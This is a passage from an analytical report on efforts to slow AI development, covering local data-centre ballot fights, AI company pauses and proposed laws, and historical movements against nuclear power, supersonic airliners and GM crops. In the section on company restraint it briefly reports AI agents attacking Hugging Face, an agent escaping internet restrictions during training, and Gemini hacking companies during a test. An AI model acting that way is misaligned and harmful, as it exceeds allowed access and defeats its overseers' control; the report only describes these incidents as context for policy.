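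Voters also recalled three city commissioners in Piqua, Ohio, and the mayor of nearby Urbana. These recalls will probably alarm councillors deciding on rezonings elsewhere more than an opinion poll would.

But most of the measures restrict future projects. State law often protects developers who already have approvals, and WVXU expects Ohio projects with permits to go ahead largely as planned. Owners of existing data centres may benefit, because limits on new construction reduce competition and could let them charge higher rents.

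In Harwood, a town of about 800 people, about three-quarters of voters rejected a measure that would have added a review for large industrial developments, according to *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* (Thornton and Ford, 2026). Timing helps explain the industry's win, because construction began less than a month after residents learned of the data centre project. A councilman warned that the measure might lead the developer to remove its site from the city, along with the tax revenue.

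Clarksville, Arkansas, voted on 1 December, also after construction had started. About 65 per cent of roughly 1,000 voters approved bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre that will get a 65 per cent property tax cut for 30 years. Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports that the developer, Serverfarm, had given the school district $150,000. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought the company's local spending had won people over and said many residents had not known about the project until building began. These two results suggest that opponents do worse once residents can see the developer's money and the construction, although two small towns are limited evidence.

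### Whether data centres decided elections

Several candidates who attacked data centres won statewide races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium, and James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to data centres' sales tax exemption. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers" in advertisements. Georgia and Maine elected governors who want to pause construction.

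Exit polls suggest that voters had the issue in mind. NBC News found that 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). An October poll by YouGov and *The Economist* also suggested that the issue mattered to voters. Among people living within about a mile of a data centre, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54 to 61 per cent between May and October, while the national share rose from 53 to 55 per cent (Mother Jones, *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves*, 2026). But the sample was probably small, because few people live that close to a data centre.

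There are good reasons to doubt that the issue decided these races. Democrats gained almost everywhere, and voters cared more about the cost of living. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that about a third of those who called data centres a major or crucial factor were Republicans. Many of them may have voted for a Republican anyway. In Nevada, where the Democrat Aaron Ford unseated Governor Joe Lombardo, the political scientist David Damore thought that Ford supporters who called the issue crucial were probably already leaning Democratic.

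Local results weaken the claim further. Heath's *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* cites an analysis by Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, which found that towns fighting data centres mostly kept voting for the same party. In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71 per cent of voters opposed allowing data centres on city land, but they comfortably re-elected a mayor who had been open to one. Lombardo, who had supported the industry, did slightly better in Boulder City than in 2022. He also lost less ground in Storey County, which has some of the state's largest data centres, than in Nevada as a whole. If data centres had cost him the election, we would expect him to have lost more ground there.

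Writers explaining an election result also tend to choose the candidates who fit their explanation. By the autumn, many Republicans were criticising data centres too, so some critics were bound to win. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire called for a moratorium and won. But Abbott had stopped issuing permits and lost, and so did Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan who backed a one-year moratorium in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

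Voters' anger at data centres is also hard to separate from their anger at electricity prices. Bills had been rising partly because of demand from data centres, but also because utilities were modernising the grid and protecting it against extreme weather, according to Associated Press' *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). A voter angry about a bill could blame the governor, the utility or a nearby data centre.

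Keith Durkin, who directs Ohio Northern University's Institute for Civics and Public Policy, found in October that 55 per cent of adults in Ohio opposed building data centres in their communities. But after the election he warned that it was "difficult to draw a direct causal line to candidate losses", because these concerns were part of a wider worry about household costs. His caution seems right, because nobody has shown that data centres decided the race. Brown beat Husted by 50 per cent to 45.1, so the issue could quite possibly have decided it by moving about one voter in 40 from Husted to Brown.

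### Statewide and national pauses

A statewide moratorium would make it harder for developers to move to the next county, but it faces veto points that local campaigns avoid. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState. In Ohio, campaigners tried to bypass the legislature with a constitutional amendment against data centres above 25 megawatts. They needed more than 413,000 signatures by July to get it on the 2026 ballot. It did not qualify, and they are still collecting signatures.

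An announced pause may stop little, as the Texas case illustrates. Abbott, who had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", said Texas would issue no new permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that some were still being issued, and the state had to shut down its automatic system. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only" and wants a stricter one until the legislature can pass restrictions. New York also has a state-level pause, and Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres.

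Unlike local measures, the national bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 is meant to use a halt to construction as leverage to get rules on AI. Most local measures would stay in force whatever Congress did about AI. Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman from Michigan, objected that "people should not want their member of Congress deciding local zoning decisions", according to *The Data Center Boom Is Colliding With the Midterms* (2026). Opponents of data centres who want local control might agree with him, even if they would welcome a halt to construction.

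The bill's prospects in the House have improved. Planetizen reports that some leading House Democrats have urged a national moratorium, including Jim McGovern, the party's senior member on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. A moratorium could therefore get a vote in 2027. But it would still have to get past the Senate and Trump, who has said that towns that reject data centres will be "backwards and poor".

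### How much capacity opponents have blocked

Three organisations publish estimates, and they count different things.

| Compiler | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Projects blocked or delayed | at least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September | Projects cancelled after sustained local opposition | at least $260 billion |
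| Relae | July to September | Projects stopped by community opposition | 16, worth about $64 billion |

Data Center Watch's figure includes projects that may only be delayed. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that the AI security company 10a Labs runs Data Center Watch but says no client pays for it. Heatmap Pro, the research service behind Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), counts only cancellations, about half of which came between July and September. Its total for that quarter, roughly $130 billion, is still double Relae's. Heatmap Pro and Relae probably differ in how they decide whether opposition caused a cancellation and how they value projects whose developers don't publish a price. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that only about 60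 per cent of projects disclose a price.

Estimates of lost computing capacity are scarcer. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Is Surging. So Are Canceled Projects* counted 25 projects cancelled in 2025, with a combined electricity demand of at least 4.7 gigawatts. That is about six times as much as an 800-megawatt campus proposed for Janesville, Wisconsin, which Ballotpedia (2026) describes as an $8 billion project with 11 buildings. At the time, local opponents were contesting at least 99 of about 770 planned data centres. About 200 more were already under construction.

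The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Dividing $260 billion by this figure would not show what share of construction opponents have stopped, because the $260 billion is the full price of projects that would have taken years to build, while the $800 billion is one year's spending, on AI as well as buildings. Developers also propose some projects that they would never have finished, even without protests.

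Cancelled capacity may also be built elsewhere. The developer of Harwood's data centre chose the site after first considering Fargo, a much larger city nearby. In Boulder City, a developer withdrew its plan for city land in July and moved the project to a federal site next door, but a federal appeals board threw out the approval for that site in October. The totals don't show how much of the cancelled capacity companies will build elsewhere or make up by getting more out of existing sites. Local opposition has clearly become expensive for developers, but how much training it has prevented is unknown.

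Future losses could be larger. According to Heatmap Pro, about $1 trillion of planned investment faced sustained or meaningful opposition by October, and roughly half the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, up from about 40 per cent earlier. If opponents stopped half of that $1 trillion, developers would have to find new sites for $500 billion of projects while more towns were adopting bans.

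### Bills, water or AI

Most local opponents object to how a data centre affects the people living near it. Ohio residents told WVXU they worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy. In Memphis, Black-led groups fought the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility as a matter of environmental justice, and Mother Jones traces much of the present opposition to that campaign. Adam Schultheis, who ran for Boulder City's council mainly on this issue and lost, said he was "not against data centers per se", only against building them where water is scarce.

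In early 2026, a poll by Climate Power, which promotes clean energy, found that voters opposed data centres powered by fossil fuels by 16 percentage points but supported ones powered by renewable energy by 25, according to Heatmap. This suggests that many of them objected to the power source rather than to AI itself. However, Climate Power has an interest in that result, and opposition has since grown. By August, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas a year earlier they had been roughly evenly split.

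Krueger, who thinks voters want a pause on AI itself, says most would even accept American companies pausing alone until Congress acts, despite competition from China. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI claims more modestly that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as rising energy prices. This is plausible, because a data centre is the only part of the AI industry where most people can protest in person. But people who tell a pollster they support a pause may still have voted against a data centre because of their electricity bill. A better test would be to ask opponents whether they would accept a quiet data centre that used little water and left their bills unchanged.

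Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full costs of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure and to protect the environment around them. An Arkansas senator has filed a bill that would require owners to pay the full cost of supplying power to their data centres. If opponents mainly care about bills and water, such measures could win many of them over without slowing AI. The measures might speed up construction by making towns more welcoming, but they will change few minds if Krueger is right.

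In Ohio, opponents seem more likely to stay active after their local project is gone than sceptics suggest. Conserve Ohio, a coalition that helped towns write their ballot measures, is now expanding to more communities and supporting the constitutional amendment. Nationally, the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch. Like the Tea Party, these campaigns have left behind local groups that can keep working between elections.

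Local groups organising against data centres could become a constituency for slowing AI if they came to see their own disputes as part of a larger one, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill gives them a reason to. So far, there is little sign that most of them see it that way. Many of Conserve Ohio's supporters, for example, would be satisfied if its amendment passed and the developers moved to Indiana.

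## Public and employee pressure on AI companies

An AI company can slow its own training even when no law or planning board forces it to. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the second half of 2026, citing safety. Other causes explain their decisions better than pressure from campaigners, who had demanded such restraint for years.

### How pressure reaches a company

Employees have the most direct influence. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes AI researchers' early successes as activists to their shared culture and their scarcity, which led companies to pay some researchers with little industry experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year. If a researcher quits over a project, the company loses skills it can't easily replace, and a competitor may gain them.

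Job candidates can apply similar pressure by choosing one company over another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because of one of the company's responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, points out that candidates might praise a safety practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. That would be preference falsification, although here it would make companies more careful.

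Employees may be losing this bargaining power, because a resignation will hurt a company less as AI becomes able to do more of the research. Anthropic says its model Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Protesters can also put pressure on a company through its investors. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990 that the *New York Times* had reported. Share prices fell by roughly 0.4 to 1 per cent around the time of a protest. The fall was larger when the protest concerned workers or consumers, and smaller when the press had already covered the company heavily, probably because investors had other information. AI companies get constant coverage, so investors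 may learn little from a march outside a company's offices. A fall in the share price also doesn't show that the company changed its behaviour.

Customers can leave a company they disapprove of, but most choose a model for its capabilities and price. A bad reputation probably matters more to recruits and legislators. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduce demand for binding rules, which gives companies that fear strict regulation a reason to offer milder measures first. A bill can therefore change a company's behaviour even if it never passes, though the company may change only enough to make legislators lose interest.

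### Google and Project Maven

Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, became public in March 2018. By April about 3,000 employees had signed a letter opposing the work. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud contract.

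The victory did not last. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In 2022 Google won a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. It fired about 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

Belfield recounts that in 2018, two Google employees organising against a censored search engine for China warned that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that employees also opposed, was small enough for Google to drop without changing its main business. Employees who want an AI company to slow down are asking it to hold back its main product, which funds their salaries.

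### What the letters achieved

No company paused in response to the open letter of March 2023. Sam Altman said a few weeks later that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not present this as a concession. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

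In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its new policy doesn't require a pause if the company lacks a significant lead over competitors. A month later, Stop the AI Race marched to demand a promise to pause if every other lab did. By June Anthropic had made a similar pledge, according to a software developer's sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches. The march may have had some influence, but the pledge was also easy to make. The post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, predicted that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one competitor would always refuse to pause.

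In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government for a way to slow AI down. Some company leaders also signed, so the letter wasn't a protest by employees against management. Amodei used its title as his slogan in September and linked to its website, which suggests the letter gave him at least a phrase and some confidence that his staff would approve.

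It is less clear that the letter changed his mind. He was already asking for mandatory testing in June, before the summer's incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. By September he also wanted AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He said this was because AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He did not cite pressure from staff or the public, but few chief executives would admit to giving in to it.

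### What the companies held back

| Restraint in 2026 | Company's stated reason | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two-week pause in some training | Safety after the Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face detected the attack itself |
| OpenAI, September: pause in training and testing its most capable models | Safety and security work | Transluce, an AI research lab, traced agent activity to OpenAI |
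| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Unauthorised behaviour | None on the tests behind the decision |
| Anthropic, November: next model's pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Security and alignment | None on the original schedule |
| Anthropic, November: 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | A first step towards a speed limit | None yet |

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses best. The August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It came after OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The September pause came within days of an incident on 20 September in which, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run. Campaigners had wanted OpenAI to stop for years, so their pressure doesn't explain why it paused in those particular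 weeks, but it may have made it harder for OpenAI to treat the incidents as routine bugs.

OpenAI's staff probably had more influence. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns its own researchers had raised. They raised those concerns as part of their jobs rather than as campaigners. Their warnings may have had more effect than a petition because the researchers knew how the model behaved.

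### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 and said no incident had caused it. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

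Anthropic said it had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It also said it had postponed the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues and would continue smaller-scale research during the delay.

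One rival explanation is that Anthropic expected a new law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the essay appeared as Democrats prepared to take over Congress in January, after an election in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI. But Anthropic had already decided on the delay. According to Tech Trenches, the company said in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, eight days before the election, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to prevent theft of its weights. Anthropic could have guessed from polls that Democrats would win, but the election still explains the timing of the essay better than it explains the delay.

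The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors in one. The prospectus also supports the security explanation. Anthropic would want to protect its weights from theft even without protests, since a competitor could profit from them.

The state of competition may also have made the delay less risky than usual. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley suggests that Anthropic was less worried about Chinese companies by then, because American companies had made their models harder to copy. He also thinks OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait without falling behind its main American rival. Neither company has confirmed his reading.

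Anthropic faced public pressure. More than a hundred people protested outside its San Francisco office, and researchers such as Jacob Coxon had resigned with public warnings. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as under pressure to respond to such warnings. This pressure may help explain why Anthropic publicised the delay and moved staff to safety work. There is no evidence that it would have started pretraining in November without the protests.

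Outsiders also can't tell how much the delay changed, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. If that is right, employees may have more influence over whether a company keeps its promises than over whether it makes them.

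Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and some funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors like caution, but they evidently didn't expect the delay to do the company serious harm.

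### Whether competitors slowed down

Google apparently did not. Freedom Bunker reports that the company released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent gains to AI improving itself, the process Amodei wants to restrain.

In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. Press attention prompted the disclosure, but there is no sign that Google slowed its training in response. An incident therefore doesn't reliably lead to a pause, at least when it is less serious than OpenAI's. Differences in company culture may also matter, but with so few companies it is hard to tell.

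OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models too. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before his second. Customers therefore saw little sign of a slowdown. Anthropic had already trained those models, so the launches don't disprove the delay.

The best independent evidence on Anthropic's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. The review ended before pretraining would have started, so it can't measure the effect of the delay. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that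 METR found most informative.

### Why cautious companies ask for laws

A company that delays a model when its competitors don't may fall behind. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the best-known AI company in the world. Amodei also says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of its lead of several months. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay like this can change which one is ahead.

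Dearnaley explains why even a company that fears catastrophe might not stop alone. Suppose it believes that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the company leads, but only 60 per cent if a less careful competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance to 60 per cent. If slowing everyone down would raise it to 90 per cent, the company should keep developing AI while sincerely asking for a law that binds all its competitors too.

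An obvious weakness of this reasoning is that every company can believe it is the careful one. If OpenAI and Anthropic each think the other would do worse, both will keep going and regard their own speed as a safety measure. The argument also doesn't show whether a company is sincere or is asking for a law because it expects Congress never to pass it.

Companies can't easily solve the problem by private agreement either. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Companies also can't check whether their rivals are keeping their promises. Amodei suggested embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, and committed Anthropic to using them. OpenAI then made the same commitment, which somewhat supports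 his claim that companies copy one another's good practices. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about competitors on the day of Amodei's second essay. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

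OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it could miss much of what makes an AI agent dangerous, because a company can train a model to use tools or hack computers without making it better at predicting text. The proposal contains no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

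### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. His second essay instead proposes five principles for legislation, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks of training a frontier model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
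2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government can block training or deployment if a model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI's contribution to its own development from accelerating out of control. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much shorter, and the company exempts safety work from it.

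Many critics consider the proposal too weak. Sanders and Casar want a ban instead. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in it "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". His claim seems overstated, since the fifth principle would let a regulator stop training altogether. But regulators would need to know when a model is dangerous, and Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell. In that case, companies could continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

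Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for doubt. In its June framework, the company said Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strict, according to The Decoder. In October *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on incident reports and outside evaluation. An Anthropic policy official soon promised to revise the override provision, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

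Other critics think the rules would protect Anthropic from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says that large labs can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules themselves. He also complains that Amodei, who says a lot about controlling AI, doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could shut it down. In response to concerns about small companies, Amodei would exempt them, as California and New York do. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the work of compliance.

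This criticism fits some of the principles better than others. Risk assessments, tests and evaluators cost a similar amount whatever a company earns, so they would burden a new competitor more than Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public. The waiting period would mostly affect the company with the most capable model, and could help others catch up. Anthropic has less to gain from that rule, unless it expects to influence where regulators set the thresholds.

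The two criticisms are compatible, because a law could keep small companies out while barely slowing the large ones. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation. He suggests writing the federal bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

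## Technologies that movements slowed before

Governments have sometimes held back a promising technology after people campaigned against it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, doubts that this will happen with AI. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he says he thinks people have delayed general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy like printing or electricity, but have never rejected one for good. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out most of the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in.

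Harrison (2023) replies in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that AI campaigners may need only a short delay. He also thinks Suleyman chose the wrong comparisons. Individual inventors developed the printing press and the telephone, but a few very large companies build frontier AI, and their governments compete with one another. Better comparisons are technologies that powerful companies or governments wanted and a movement opposed.

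### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, a year after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. Boeing won the contract, and the government paid most of the development costs. Many people objected to the loud boom that a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole route. When the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City in 1964 to see how residents would react, about a quarter said they could never learn to live with the booms.

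William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups eventually lobbied Congress to end the US supersonic airliner programme, which by Harrison's account received over $1 billion in public money. In March 1971 the House voted to end its funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 votes to 46.

Harrison suspects that technical problems and rising costs mattered more than the campaign. Boeing had already abandoned its first design as too heavy, and Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition in Congress, mostly attacked the project as a waste of taxpayers' money. But Concorde also went far over budget, and Britain and France finished it anyway. A new British government had wanted to cancel it in 1964, then found that the treaty with France had no exit clause. Boeing's project needed money from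 Congress every year, which gave its opponents repeated chances to stop it. If three senators had switched sides in 1971, the funding would have survived in the Senate. Campaigners could have changed that many votes even if most senators cared mainly about the cost.

The cancellation was permanent. In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flights over land, a rule that lasted until at least 2025, when Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, but only 14 ever flew for airlines, partly because they burned so much fuel. Supporters of Boeing's airliner had warned that America would lose its lead in aviation, but it didn't. If Concorde had made money, Congress might well have changed its mind.

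### Nuclear power in four democracies

The anti-nuclear movement is a better test, because people in many countries opposed the same technology at the same time. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared four of these countries in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He rated each political system on how open it was to new demands and how well the government could carry out its policies.

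| Country | Open to new demands | Able to carry out its policies | What opponents achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | A change in official policy |
| United States | Yes | No | Delays and stalemate |
| West Germany | No | No | Delays and stalemate |
| France | No | Yes | Very little |

West German opponents had little influence on the main parties, so they sued and occupied building sites. They occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the utility never built it. American opponents mostly used licensing hearings and the courts. In France, a protester died in a clash with police near the Creys-Malville reactor site in 1977, but construction continued. By the end of the 1980s, nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of French electricity.

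Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Its parliament then decided to close every reactor by 2010, but let the industry finish the reactors already under construction. Only two of the 12 had closed by 2010, when parliament abandoned the plan.

Economic conditions could explain much of this without any movement. American electricity demand grew far more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made reactors expensive to finance, and utilities were cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. France suffered from the same oil crisis and built faster, so economic conditions alone don't determine the outcome. However, France had little coal or oil, and its state-owned utility could borrow cheaply. Kitschelt also had only one country for each combination of ratings, so almost any other difference between the countries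 could explain his results equally well.

Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* reduces this problem by covering 18 wealthy countries before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. He agrees that political institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites and how achievable the movement's goal was. Which political conditions helped most depended on what the movement demanded. A campaign to block a planned reactor may therefore need different allies from a campaign to close one that is already running.

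Cost and protest are also hard to separate, because protest raised the cost. According to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, safety oversight made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. The group argues that opposition and regulation also led companies to build fewer reactors and try fewer designs, which slowed their progress in learning to build them cheaply. If so, restricting the use of the technology also slowed its development. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that construction costs had also risen considerably in France, where opponents had much less power to obstruct construction.

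The German movement had its greatest success decades later. Anti-nuclear campaigners had helped found the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998 and persuaded its coalition partner to accept a slow phase-out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, which Harrison says was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. A few months later, the Fukushima accident in Japan set off huge protests. The Greens were threatening Merkel's party in state elections, and she reversed her decision. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis.

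Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but France and Britain kept their reactors running, so the accident can't be the whole explanation. Germany also had a strong anti-nuclear party, the Greens, and a phase-out plan that had been law until 2010, which Merkel could revive. Harrison estimates that protests made the phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely. That seems reasonable for the 2011 marches but low for the decades of campaigning that produced the Greens.

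Coal plants and electricity imports replaced much of the nuclear power that Germany gave up. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A movement that stops one technology can leave people worse off if the replacement is more dangerous.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Large shipments of American genetically modified (GM) soya began reaching Europe in 1996, the same year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups and small farmers demanded labels on GM food and a halt to new approvals. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until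 the EU had stricter labelling and tracing rules. Approvals resumed in May 2004, once those rules applied.

The campaign against GM crops would probably have found fewer supporters without mad cow disease, which was unrelated to genetic modification but gave Europeans a good reason to distrust officials who told them food was safe. Harrison considers it a trigger event, along with the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and notes that neither showed GM crops to be dangerous. He thinks opponents succeeded partly because they talked more about injustice than risk and attacked particular companies (some called Monsanto "Monsatan").

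Weak demand mattered too. Early GM crops made farming easier but offered shoppers nothing new, and ordinary soya and maize were still available. Yet British shoppers had bought large quantities of a clearly labelled GM tomato purée from 1996, when it was cheaper than the ordinary kind. Supermarkets stopped selling it only in 1999, after the controversy had spread. The campaign therefore seems to have caused some of the consumers' reluctance.

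The United States suspected that Europe's moratorium on genetically modified (GM) crops was meant to protect European farmers. It complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. Trade interests may have made the policy easier for some governments to support, but the moratorium also hurt European companies that were developing GM crops, such as Novartis and Zeneca.

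Harrison puts the anti-GM movement's contribution at 30 to 50 percentage points, among his highest estimates. Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops lasted less than six years, but GM farming there never recovered. European farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, and account for 0.05 per cent of the world's GM planting.

Outside Europe, the area planted with GM crops roughly doubled between 1999 and 2004, and Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed. But Europe's refusal did slow one crop abroad. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat after North American farmers warned that European and Japanese buyers would reject it. A large market can evidently influence what companies develop in other countries, at least when those companies need its customers.

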